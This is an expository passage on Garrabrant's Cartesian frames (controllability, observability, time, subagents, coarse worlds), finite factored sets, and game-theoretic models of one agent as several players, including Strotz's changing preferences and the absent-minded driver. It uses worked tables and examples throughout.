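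The first step also proves the stronger result that if S is observable and the agent can ensure it, S holds whatever anyone does. One row lies inside S, so every column has an entry in S, and since no column is mixed, every column lies entirely inside S. But a property can have no mixed columns and still not be observable. In the first umbrella table, each column determines whether it rains, but the agent can't make its choice depend on the rain.

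At one extreme, a bystander with a single option controls nothing and observes everything, because "do this if S, otherwise do this" is always available. At the other, an agent that picks which of the four umbrella worlds comes about controls all fourteen non-trivial properties and observes none of them.

An agent that gains options can therefore observe less. An agent that must always carry an umbrella counts as observing the rain. If it gains the option of leaving the umbrella at home but can't see the weather, it no longer counts as observing the rain.

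### Defying a forecast

The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. From any list, he built a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first place, from the second entry in its second place, and so on. If this sequence were the hundredth entry, it would differ from itself in its hundredth place. Likewise, an agent that could observe what it controls would have an option whose result in some column is in S exactly when it is not in S. Shah compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false".

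We can also put this in terms of fixed points. The option in the proof defines a function that takes a supposed answer to "Does S hold?" and returns the answer that results when the agent acts on that supposition. This function turns yes into no and no into yes, so it has no fixed point. The contrarian and the copier from the Prisoner's Dilemma failed to settle on an outcome for the same reason.

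The opposite instruction, "a₁ if S, otherwise a₀", maps yes to yes and no to no, so it has two fixed points. In the single-column frame, both a₀ and a₁ fit its description. Having two suitable options doesn't prevent S from being observable, since the definition requires only at least one.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) introduces frames to philosophers with Newcomb's problem, in which the outcome of a decision depends on a prediction of that decision. The player takes either one box or that box and another, and a predictor has filled the first box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The frame is a table with a row for each choice and a column for each state of the first box. The player controls how many boxes to take but not whether the first one is full. In two of the four cells, the predictor is wrong.

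One could also write a frame with a single column, for a predictor that is always right. Taking only the first box then leads to a world in which that box was full, and taking both leads to one in which it was empty, so the player controls whether the first box is full. The formalism can express both sides of the dispute over Newcomb's problem, but the modeller has to choose a side before drawing the table.

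In any frame, the contents of the box can't be both observable and controllable. This is awkward for the version with a transparent box, where the player sees the contents and the contents depend on what the player would do. A frame in which the player's strategy determines the contents must classify them as unobservable, even though the player can see them.

The theorem is compatible with someone reading a reliable forecast of their own behaviour. As Shah stresses, a property is not "observable" under the definition if the agent lacks even one of the conditional options. Someone could read a forecast and respond to it in many ways, as long as they weren't free to falsify it. A frame would represent their limited options, but the forecast would not be observable in it.

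Garrabrant hoped that a notion of time derived from frames would help with cases where two agents each decide by modelling what the other will do. In a footnote, Garrabrant mentions "agent simulates predictor", a problem in which the agent can work out what the predictor will forecast. Garrabrant sees such problems as a reason to doubt that the world divides into a single true set of variables, but doesn't argue for this there.

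Some self-referential cases, such as the copier facing the contrarian, cannot be written as frames, because a frame, like the normal form, must have exactly one entry in every cell.

### When two frames describe the same situation

Two rows whose worlds match in every column give the agent the same option. Garrabrant and colleagues treat such rows as a single act and merge duplicate columns in the same way. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their tables differ only in the names of their rows and columns after all duplicates are merged. Garrabrant proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) that equivalent frames have the same controllable and observable properties.

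This resembles the step from a full normal form to a reduced one, but the cells hold worlds instead of payoffs, so two rows with different worlds remain separate even if their payoffs are equal.

If we delete duplicates, we can describe observation in a second way. In the second umbrella table, we can split the agent into one that decides what to do in rain and another that decides what to do in sun. Each has two options, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, one for each row. Garrabrant proves that, in general, S is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to one built from two such agents, one facing only worlds in S and the other facing only worlds outside S. A game tree represents the same situation with two information sets and a separate choice at each.

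The three-turn centipede game shows how far this falls short of recovering a whole tree. Player 1 gets a second turn only if player 2 has continued, so by then player 1 knows what player 2 did. But in player 1's frame, only trivial properties are observable. If player 1 stops at once, the game ends in the same world whatever player 2 had planned, so every non-trivial property has a mixed column. A property counts as observable only if the agent can make all of its choices, including the first, depend on it, so a single frame doesn't show what an agent learns during the game.

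To compare agents with different options, we need morphisms. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, where g maps each option in A to an option in B and h maps each state in F to a state in E. They must satisfy a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a and f, which means that option a in state h(f) produces the same world as option g(a) in state f. If a morphism exists, the second agent is at least as strong as the first, in that it can ensure everything the first can.

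In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and each world is a number for how much she likes the result. The seaside road gives 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, while the highway always gives 5. She then discovers a country road that always gives 6. A morphism from the old frame to the new one maps each old road and each kind of weather to itself. Before the discovery, she controls nothing, because every property she can ensure includes 5 and every property she can prevent excludes it. Afterwards, she controls whether the result is 5, because the highway ensures it and the country road prevents it.

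Swapping a frame's rows and columns gives its dual, in which the environment takes the agent's place. The two farmers' frames are duals of each other. If one farmer can ensure a property, the other can't prevent it, because the row that ensures it and the column that would prevent it share a cell, and the outcome in that cell can't both have and lack the property.

Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces. Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, notes that writers on linear logic, a logic in which it matters how often an assumption is used, have described Chu spaces as two-player games since the early 1990s. Vannucci instead makes each row a full combination of all players' strategies and each column an outcome, and the cell records whether that combination leads to that outcome. This covers games with any number of players, but the rows no longer show what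 one agent can do.

Vannucci also uses an older idea from game theory that matches ensurability. A group of players is α-effective for a set of outcomes if it has strategies that keep the result in the set whatever the others do. It is β-effective if, for anything the others might do, it has a reply that puts the result in the set. In the first umbrella table, the agent is β-effective for matching the weather, because there is a right choice for rain and a right choice for sun. It is not α-effective unless it can see the weather, because otherwise it doesn't know which choice to make.

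A frame records more than what its agent can ensure. In the two games that van Benthem and colleagues compare, Alice can ensure the same sets of outcomes. But her frame has two rows in the first game and four in the second, with no duplicate rows in either, so the frames preserve the difference in what she can leave to Bob.

### Options without preferences

Decision theorists mostly study how to evaluate acts, and Garrabrant and colleagues offer frames as a way to study the acts themselves. They cite Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition the agent can make true at will, which is close to "ensurable". By design, a frame omits the agent's preferences, the probability of each column and which row it would be rational to choose.

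We can add preferences with one function that assigns each world a payoff for the agent and another that assigns it a payoff for the environment. Replacing each world with its pair of payoffs gives an ordinary normal form, in which worlds with equal payoffs are again indistinguishable, as in the two entry games. Garrabrant admits that giving the environment preferences is "a bit weird", though it makes sense if the environment is another player.

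The lack of probabilities doesn't affect the disjointness theorem, which concerns only which options exist. But it means a frame can't distinguish a predictor that is right 99% of the time from one that is right half the time, since the frame would have the same columns for both. It also can't express the equilibrium of Matching Pennies unless one adds randomised strategies and a way to weigh their results.

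Cartesian frames do, however, assume that the agent chooses freely. As Shah notes, this means that one can't apply them directly to deterministic physical laws, and that they describe how agency looks from the inside. Frames also don't test whether something is an agent. Shah gives the deliberately unnatural example of the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets may or may not melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. By the definitions, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot, but controls nothing.

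Because a frame does not represent motives, it can show that the incumbent in the entry game observes entry and can fight, but it does not give us a reason to expect the incumbent to accommodate.

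## Cartesian frames: time, parts of an agent and levels of description

In the three-turn centipede game, player 1 knows by the third turn that player 2 has continued. A single frame can't represent this, because each row is a plan for the whole game. Garrabrant solves this by drawing another frame for the same agent, in which the agent's past choices are part of the environment.

### A number chosen digit by digit

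In Garrabrant's example, two players, Yosef and Zoe, together choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second after seeing his, and Yosef picks the third after seeing hers. The possible worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111.

Zoe picks one of four rules for the second digit: always 0, always 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef picks a first digit and one of four rules for the third: always 0, always 1, copy the second digit or reverse it. His frame therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 rows and 4 columns.

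| Yosef | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| **1, then reverse** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

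(A complete strategy would also cover what Yosef would do after the first digit he didn't pick. He has 2⁵ = 32 complete strategies, which reduce to these eight once we merge duplicates.)

The second digit is not observable in this frame. An observable property must have the same value throughout each column, but in the column where Zoe copies, the second digit is 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four. Yosef can still use the second digit when he picks the third, though not when he picks the first.

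Garrabrant separates the two decisions by moving the first to the environment's side, an operation called externalising. We sort the rows into two groups by their first digit and let the environment choose the group. Each new column pairs a group with one of Zoe's strategies, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 columns. Merging duplicates leaves four, one for each value of the first two digits. Yosef no longer chooses the group, so each new row combines one old row from each group. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 rows, one for every way of making the third digit depend on the first two. The second digit is now observable, because each column fixes it and the rows include every possible response to it.

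Yosef has more rows after losing a choice because an old plan that began with 0 didn't specify what he would do after a 1, and the new plans do.

Garrabrant calls a property observable after a given time if it is observable in the frame that results from externalising everything up to that time. This definition also fixes the problem with the centipede game. Externalising player 1's first move gives a frame with two rows, for player 1 stopping or continuing at the third turn, and three columns: player 1 stopped at once, player 2 stopped, or both continued. In this frame, player 1 observes whether player 2 stopped.

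### Less control, more information

A partition of W sorts the worlds into groups, with each world in exactly one group. If worlds are complete histories, each moment defines a partition that groups together the histories that agree on everything up to that moment. At the start, all the worlds are in one group. Each later partition subdivides the groups of the one before, until each world has its own group at the end. Externalising each partition in turn produces a sequence of frames, each representing the agent from the corresponding moment onwards.

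A set of eight numbers has 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so there are 256 properties that Yosef might control or observe. Counting them in each frame gives:

| | Rows | Columns | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| **After the first digit** | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **After the third digit** | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

After the first digit, for example, each column contains two numbers, and Yosef decides between them. He controls a property if it includes exactly one number from each column, and he observes it if it includes both numbers or neither from each column. There are 2⁴ = 16 properties of each kind.

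Garrabrant proves that, in general, an agent never gains a controllable property or loses an observable one as time passes. Control can't grow because the earlier agent could make any choice that the later one could, along with the choices that have since moved to the environment. Observable properties can't be lost because each of the later agent's options is a list with one earlier option for each thing it may already have done. If the earlier agent could combine any two options into "the first if S, otherwise the second", the later agent can combine any two lists in the same way, entry by entry. Garrabrant describes time as a kind of ritual in which an agent gives up control over the world and becomes able to condition on it.

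Zoe's move has no line in the table because it changes nothing in Yosef's frame. Externalising the first two digits gives the same sixteen rows and four columns as externalising the first alone. The second digit is therefore "observable after the first digit" even though Zoe hasn't picked it yet. As before, a property can be called observable before the information is available.

Garrabrant prefers to keep all the worlds and use time to distinguish them, though one could also model time by removing worlds as they become impossible. In his approach, the frame for Yosef after the first digit still has columns for both possible values of that digit.

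Internalising, the reverse of externalising, gives the agent a choice that belonged to the environment. If we internalise the weather in the first umbrella table, where the agent can't see the rain, we get an agent that can pick any of the four worlds. If we then externalise the weather, we get the four-row table of an agent that can see the rain. These two steps have changed the frame, so rain was not observable in the original. Applied to the four-row table, the same steps give back that table. This test works for any property and any agent with at least one option, and it is one of the nine definitions of observability in *cartesian frames definitions*, a reference list for Garrabrant's posts.

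### Members of a team

The later Yosef is an example of what Garrabrant calls a subagent. Garrabrant and colleagues also use the term for a corporation's departments. An assistant who works in sales, for instance, is part of the sales department and of the whole company, but not of the finance department.

Suppose the sales department sets a high or low price, the finance department sets a large or small budget, and the market turns out strong or weak. The corporation's frame has four rows, one for each combination of price and budget, and two columns. The frame for sales has two rows and four columns, because the budget is now part of the environment. Both frames contain the same eight worlds. The corporation can ensure that the price is high and the budget large, but neither department can ensure this alone.

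In general, if a world f(x, y, z) depends on three choices, the team chooses the pair (x, y) and faces z, while the member chooses x and faces the pair (y, z). The member is called a multiplicative subagent of the team because the team's options are the product of its members' options.

The corporation's frame doesn't determine how its departments work together. If finance sets the budget without knowing the price, it has two options. If we externalise the price, finance has four options, because it can choose a budget for each price. Both versions of finance are multiplicative subagents of the same corporation. So a frame for the whole agent can leave out sequential structure among its parts, just as a payoff table can leave out what each player saw before choosing.

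Frames for the parts may not determine the whole either. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the world records only whether somebody pressed it. Alice's frame has one column in which the environment presses the button and one in which it doesn't. The environment here is Bob, but her frame would look the same if a third person, Charlie, could press the button too.

The tensor is the operation that forms a team. The rows of the resulting frame are all pairs of the members' options, and its columns are all the ways of filling in the rest of the world that are consistent with both members' frames. Alice and Bob's tensor has two columns. In the first, the button gets pressed only if one of them presses it, and in the second it always gets pressed, as if by Charlie. To describe a team of exactly two, we have to delete the second column, which gives what Garrabrant calls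 a sub-tensor. If the worlds recorded who pressed the button, we could recover the team's frame from Alice's and Bob's.

### Before and after a commitment

An agent that commits to a smaller set of options becomes an additive subagent of its former self, with the same columns but fewer rows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with their driver, who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. If she commits to avoiding the country road, its row disappears, which leaves the frame she had before she discovered that road. A frame therefore represents an option the agent has renounced and one it has never heard of in the same way.

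The word "additive" refers to the sum of two agents, which can do anything that either of them can. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant compares the sum and the tensor using a supervisor and two robots. If the supervisor first picks a robot to take over and then picks that robot's action, while the other robot runs by itself, the supervisor is the sum of the two agents. If it controls both robots at once, it is their tensor.

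The sum gives the environment more freedom than one might expect. Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, shows this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Take one version of Alice who has committed to cooperating and another who has committed to defecting, each facing a Bob who may cooperate or defect. Their sum has two rows, but it has 2 × 2 = 4 columns, because each column specifies what Bob does against the first Alice and, separately, what he does against the second:

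| | C to both | C to the first, D to the second | D to the first, C to the second | D to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | CC | CC | CD | CD |
| **Alice defects** | DC | DD | DC | DD |

This is the frame of Hume's first farmer, whose neighbour sees the move and can respond to it. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob moves without seeing what Alice does, so we must keep only the first and last columns, which gives a sub-sum. To put an agent's possible commitments back together, we therefore also need to know whether anyone else can see which commitment it made.

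Garrabrant proves that every subagent relation consists of an additive step, in which the agent makes a commitment, followed by a multiplicative step, in which the subagent is a member of the resulting team. In one example, some children are deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. Alice the football player is a subagent of the undecided group, because the group can commit to football and Alice is then one member of its team.

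Subagents need not be weaker than the agents they belong to, however. Suppose Alice and Bob will share either cake or pie, and Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob. The team's frame has one column and two rows, cake and pie. Alice's frame has two columns for Bob's possible choices and three rows:

| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| **Cake** | cake | cake |
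| **Pie** | pie | pie |
| **Leave it to Bob** | cake | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team because she is a member of it. But if she commits to making the decision herself, the third row disappears, the two columns become duplicates, and her frame reduces to the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice. In this sense, a subagent isn't always a smaller part of another agent.

### What preferences would add

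In the entry game, the incumbent would like to deter the entrant by committing to fight. In the incumbent's frame, this commitment deletes the row for accommodating but leaves the columns, in which the entrant comes in or stays out, unchanged. Yet the incumbent commits in order to change what the entrant does. To represent that, we need payoffs for both firms and a theory of how the entrant would respond.

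Cartesian frames can represent the parts of an agent, but not whether those parts disagree. For example, Arnold and Eppie, the two sides of a person buying a snack, want different things. They are multiplicative subagents of that person, but their frames would be the same if both wanted sherbet.

Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help with the question of whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, and the reverse. They contrast their approach with Arrow's theorem, which is about combining people's rankings of a fixed set of alternatives into one group ranking. Frames combine actions instead of preferences, and a group may have options that none of its members has, just as a corporation can do things that no employee can. But judging whether the group chose rationally requires a standard such as maximising expected utility, and frames contain neither utilities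 nor probabilities. Frames can describe what an agent's parts could do separately or together, but not why they might fail to cooperate.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

Any set of worlds leaves out some details. For example, one description of Amy's day might include whether she had a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, and a finer one might also include the colour of her socks. A function from the fine worlds to the coarse ones drops the extra details, and applying it to every cell of a fine frame gives a coarse frame.

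This can change what an agent counts as observing. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, Garrabrant describes an AI that receives a number and must say whether it is prime. The AI can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or say something without thinking, which leaves it cold. It can also waste energy and then say something anyway. In the table below, the letters stand, in order, for a prime (P) or non-prime (N), an accurate (A) or inaccurate (I) answer, and a hot (H) or cold (C) AI.

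| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
| **Compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **Say "prime" without thinking** | PAC | NIC |
| **Say "not prime" without thinking** | PIC | NAC |
| **Waste energy, say "prime"** | PAH | NIH |
| **Waste energy, say "not prime"** | PIH | NAH |

To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need a row that matches the third row for primes and the fourth row for non-primes, with the entries PAC and NAC. No such row exists, because answering correctly in both cases requires computing, which produces heat. So whether the number is prime is not observable, even though the AI can always give the right answer.

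If we ignore the heat, the last two rows duplicate the third and fourth, leaving four distinct rows: PA, NA; PI, NI; PA, NI; and PI, NA. These cover every combination of answers, so the AI now observes whether the number is prime. For the same reason, someone with four buttons could count as observing another player's move when the worlds recorded only payoffs, but not when they also recorded the buttons.

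Coarsening the description of the world can make a property observable but never unobservable, provided the coarse worlds still determine whether the property holds. Under the same condition, coarsening doesn't change whether the property is controllable.

Garrabrant explains the asymmetry by saying that when an agent follows a conditional plan, its behaviour in each case must be indistinguishable from that of an agent following the corresponding unconditional plan. The two agents differ internally, and a property is observable only if the worlds omit that difference. The AI can also remove the difference by committing to spend the energy whatever it does. This deletes the two cold rows, and primality is observable in the remaining four without any coarsening.

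Both coarsening and the passage of time can make a property observable, and Garrabrant suggested that a single definition might cover both. A commenter argued that the two are different because externalising a choice rearranges the table without changing the set of worlds in it, whereas ignoring the heat is like replacing every cold world with the matching hot one, which removes the cold worlds.

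Externalising the decision to compute gives a frame with columns in which the AI has already decided not to compute, and in those columns it still can't match its answer to the number. This shows that time makes a property observable by fixing earlier choices that couldn't depend on it, whereas coarsening hides the traces the agent leaves when it responds to the property.

### What Garrabrant left open

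At the end of the series, Garrabrant listed ways in which the framework was incomplete, and most wanted to develop its treatment of time. In the account above, the modeller supplies the sequence of partitions, although the original hope was to derive time from the table. Garrabrant sketched an alternative that uses pairs of partitions for which some subagent could choose between the groups of the first while observing the groups of the second. One could then ask how detailed the choice can be for a given amount of observation. Garrabrant thought that the boundary of what is possible "looks a lot like time", but didn't develop the idea.

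Garrabrant called logical uncertainty a major open problem. This is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Frames handle uncertainty about the weather because there is a possible world with rain and a possible world with sun. Now suppose the AI receives a particular large number and hasn't yet worked out whether it is prime. We would like a column for each answer, but one answer is mathematically impossible, so no possible world can go in its column.

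Another difficulty arises when an agent receives a proof about itself. In Garrabrant's description of "agent simulates predictor", the agent has to choose after receiving a proof that it will take a certain action, but its choice determines whether it receives that proof. If the agent controls which proof it gets, the disjointness theorem implies that it can't also observe the proof.

Garrabrant wanted to say that an agent's decision about how to respond to a proof comes before the proof in "logical time", an order of reasoning that need not match the order of events. The proof must also compress the agent's deliberation, or the agent couldn't understand it, so some of its details would not be true inputs. The partitions used for Yosef and Zoe order events within a history, but not steps of reasoning.

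Frames also lack mixed strategies, in which players set the probability of each action and then choose at random. Garrabrant suggested extending the theory by weakening observation, so that an agent only has to be able to respond to its observations in certain ways, such as continuously. Two players could then each choose a probability while knowing the other's.

The copier and the contrarian from the Prisoner's Dilemma show why this might help. If both must make definite moves, no outcome satisfies both rules. But if the copier cooperates with the same probability as the contrarian, and the contrarian cooperates with one minus the copier's probability, both rules hold when each probability is one half. This works because every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, whereas a function that swaps yes and no has none.

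The cake-and-pie example contains a hint of the same idea, since leaving the decision to Bob is like tossing a coin that the environment can't see. Garrabrant conjectured informally that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when adding and removing options of this kind can turn one frame into the other.

### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's later work on finite factored sets returns to the problem of time. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021), the host introduces the subject with the example of chess, where my guess about your next move influences my move, which influences yours. The aim is to model such dependencies without taking belief or agency as basic.

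A factored set is a set with several partitions, called factors, such that choosing one group from each factor picks out exactly one element. The eight three-digit binary numbers form a factored set if the factors are the three digits. They also form one if the factors are the first digit, whether the second digit matches the first, and the third digit. The history of a property is the smallest collection of factors that determines it, and one property comes before another if its history is part of the other's. When matching is a factor, the history of the second digit contains both the first digit and whether the two match, so the first digit comes before the second. When the factors are the three digits, neither of these digits comes before the other.

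Probabilities can help choose between factorisations. Suppose the first digit is 1 four times in five, and Zoe copies it nine times in ten, whether it is 0 or 1. The chance that the two digits match is 90% for either value of the first digit, but it is about 97% when the second digit is 1 and about 69% when the second digit is 0. Matching is therefore independent of the first digit but not of the second, which favours the factorisation in which the first digit comes earlier.

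This partly closes the gap in Garrabrant's account of time, because the order now comes from the factors and the modeller no longer has to list the moments in advance. But the definition of a factored set drops the division between agent and environment, so the modeller has to add it back to ask what Yosef controls. The definition also still begins with a set of possible worlds, so the problem of logical uncertainty remains.

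## One agent treated as several players

Game theory can treat the Yosef who picks the first digit and the Yosef who picks the third as separate players, each with his own payoffs, so it can show them wanting different things. Cartesian frames can separate the two but can't give them different preferences. Theorists have modeled one agent as several players both when the agent's preferences change over time and when the agent forgets.

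### Preferences that change overnight

Suppose that on any given day, Nora counts anything that happens on later days at half its value. Tomorrow she can pay 6, and if she does, she gets 10 the day after. Today the cost and the reward both lie in the future, so the deal is worth −3 + 5 = 2, and she plans to take it. Tomorrow the cost is immediate and only the reward counts half, so the deal is worth −6 + 5 = −1, and she turns it down even though she has learned nothing new. This is called dynamic inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when the agent makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

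Nora's trouble comes from treating the present as special, not from impatience alone. If value halved with each day of delay, the deal would be worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 today and −1 tomorrow, and she would refuse it on both days.

In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz proposed treating such a person as a collection of selves. As Piccione and Rubinstein explain in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), the person decides at each information set but can't control what she will do at later ones, and the selves' plans must form an equilibrium. Suppose Nora can spend 1 today on a contract that forces her to pay tomorrow. In the table below, the first number is the value to today's self and the second is the value to tomorrow's.

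| | Pay if free to choose | Refuse if free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave it open** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Buy the contract** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

If neither self randomises, then in the only Nash equilibrium today's self buys the contract and tomorrow's self plans to refuse if free. The purchase makes sense with two players, though a single player with settled preferences would have no reason to pay to remove her own options.

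The general version of this construction is called the agent form. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) credits it to Harold Kuhn's 1953 work. The agent form assigns a separate player to each information set and gives that player the same payoff as the original player who moves there. Selten used it in 1975 to define perfect equilibrium for game trees, so that a mistake at one information set doesn't make a mistake at another any more likely. Unlike Nora's selves, the players made from one original player have no conflict of interest with each other.

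Treating one decision maker as several players, one at each information set, makes no difference if she has settled preferences and a perfect memory. Her whole strategy is optimal if, at each information set, she could not do better by changing only her action there. At information sets her strategy never reaches, this also requires suitable beliefs about where she is. This property, which Piccione and Rubinstein call "no single improvement," fails when her memory is imperfect.

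### A Prisoner's Dilemma with oneself

Kavka's *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) questions the common view that the theory of individual choice has fewer problems than that of collective choice. He argues partly from inner conflicts, such as Arnold and Eppie's over gelato and granola.

Nora's selves can face a similar dilemma if the offer comes every day. For today's self, paying today is worth −1 and a payment tomorrow is worth +2. These are Row's payoffs in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. Tomorrow's self gains even more from a payment today, because it collects the 10 after the cost has passed. Each self would rather skip its own payment, but both prefer two payments to none.

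The selves move in sequence, like Hume's farmers, and a later self can do nothing for an earlier one. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people can still reach a kind of bargain with themselves by treating today's choice as a precedent. If Nora believes that skipping today means skipping every day, she compares 0 with −1 + 2 + 2 and so on, and doesn't skip. The bargain fails when she finds a reason to count today as an exception.

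Moreh (1993) challenged Kavka's account in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, and Kavka replied the same year in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*. An obvious objection to any such account is that parts of a person, like Arnold and Eppie, may not be free to choose independently. One possible reply is that a player, by definition, needs only options, a ranking of outcomes and a choice that the other player's choice doesn't fix, and so doesn't need a separate body or memory.

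The reply works better for Nora's selves than for Arnold and Eppie, because yesterday's choice is already settled when today's self acts. But Ainslie's bargain depends on a link between the choices. If skipping today is good evidence of skipping tomorrow, the cells where one self pays and the other skips become unlikely, much as they did for a player facing a replica. The selves therefore resemble the table's independent players less as the bargain becomes more successful.

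*Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* uses team reasoning, in which each member asks what the group should do instead of what is best for itself. Nora's selves would then both pay. This resolves the dilemma by changing how the players reason, but leaves open when a person will see her future selves as teammates.

### Three ways to forget

A player has perfect recall if, at every information set, she remembers which information sets she has passed through and what she did at each. *Conditional Recall* (2025), drawing on work by Ritzberger, splits this into three requirements, none of which implies the others. A player must remember her own moves, retain what she has learned, and tell past, present and future apart.

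A player who will forget what she knows can have reason to abandon a good plan partway through. In a simple version of an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a player sees how a fair coin lands. She can stop and receive 2, or continue, but then she forgets how it landed and has to call it. She receives 3 for correctly calling heads, 4 for correctly calling tails, and nothing for a wrong call. Her best plan is to stop on heads, and to continue on tails and call tails, which is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on average. But if the coin lands heads, she would rather continue and call heads, which gives her 3 instead of 2.

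Battigalli objected in 1997 that a player can't change what she will do at a later point if, once there, she can't see that the plan has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied with the example of an officer who can see the enemy but can't describe its position to the artillery. The officer may still be able to send an order to fire. Adding such an order as a separate move would create a different tree, and the original tree doesn't specify whether the player has this power.

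Forgetting an earlier choice causes a different problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Going right twice gives a payoff of 2, going left twice gives 1, and a mismatch gives 0. The best strategy is to go right both times. But if the two choices are treated as made by separate players, going left twice is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone creates a mismatch. This would be true even if the payoff for going right twice were a million. Dividing the agent this way therefore adds an equilibrium that nobody planning the whole game would choose.

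### The absent-minded driver

More strangely, treating one agent as several players discards the agent's past and future. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver sits in a bar planning her trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look identical, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has already passed another.

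Both intersections belong to one information set, so a strategy must assign the same action to both. This leaves only two strategies, "exit", which earns 0, and "continue", which earns 1. If the driver picks between them at random before leaving the bar, her expected payoff is between 0 and 1, and she never gets home.

But suppose she tosses a coin at each intersection. She leaves at the first exit with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/4 and not at all with probability 1/4, for an expected payoff of 0 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If she continues with probability p each time, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so her expected payoff is

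4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

So the rule that a table contains every outcome its tree can reach has an exception. It held for the farmers and the firms because no play of those games passed through the same information set twice. The driver's table has only two cells, the disastrous area and the motel, so it leaves out home and fails even the weakest standard of representation. We could repair it by adding a row for every probability between 0 and 1, but we would first need to know that the driver can randomise afresh at each intersection, and her list of pure strategies doesn't include that information.

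A mixed strategy randomises once, before play, over complete strategies, while a behavioural strategy randomises separately each time the player has to move. Game theorists rarely have to worry about the difference, because Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are interchangeable for a player with perfect recall. For every strategy of one kind, there is one of the other kind that gives each ending the same probability, whatever the other players do.

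The driver can get home with a behavioral strategy but never with a mixed one, so the two kinds of strategy are not equivalent. In the left–right game, a mixed strategy can achieve what no behavioral strategy can. A player who tosses one coin beforehand to decide between two lefts and two rights never has a mismatch, while a player who tosses a new coin for each choice has a mismatch half the time.

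A lone decision maker can do strictly better by randomising than with any pure strategy only if they forget in the way the driver does, which Piccione and Rubinstein named absentmindedness. John Isbell showed this in 1957. If no path crosses an information set twice, the probability of an action there enters each path's probability at most once. The expected payoff is then linear in that probability, so it reaches its maximum at 0 or 1, where the player isn't randomising. The driver's payoff contains p², so it can peak between 0 and 1.

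Isbell interpreted the forgetful agent as an organisation whose members share the same interests but can't communicate, and so work from common instructions. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones and can't contact them during the day. With a pure strategy, the system would show every user the same content and learn little. It can experiment only if each phone randomises separately.

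### The plan and the intersection

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. At the bar she plans to continue, for a payoff of 1. On reaching an intersection, she reasons that under this plan she is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting would then be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so she wants to exit. But if she reasons this way, she would have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first, and she ought to continue. Whichever action she settles on, she has a reason to take the other, as with the copier and the contrarian.

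Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. If she plans to continue with probability 2/3, she always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so when she is at an intersection, she should assign probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to its being the first. If she can now choose a new probability for this intersection and any later one, keeping to 2/3 is worth 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6, whereas switching to 1/3 is worth 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.8. The only probability of continuing that she would never want to revise is 4/9, but from the bar that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 she expects from continuing with probability 2/3.

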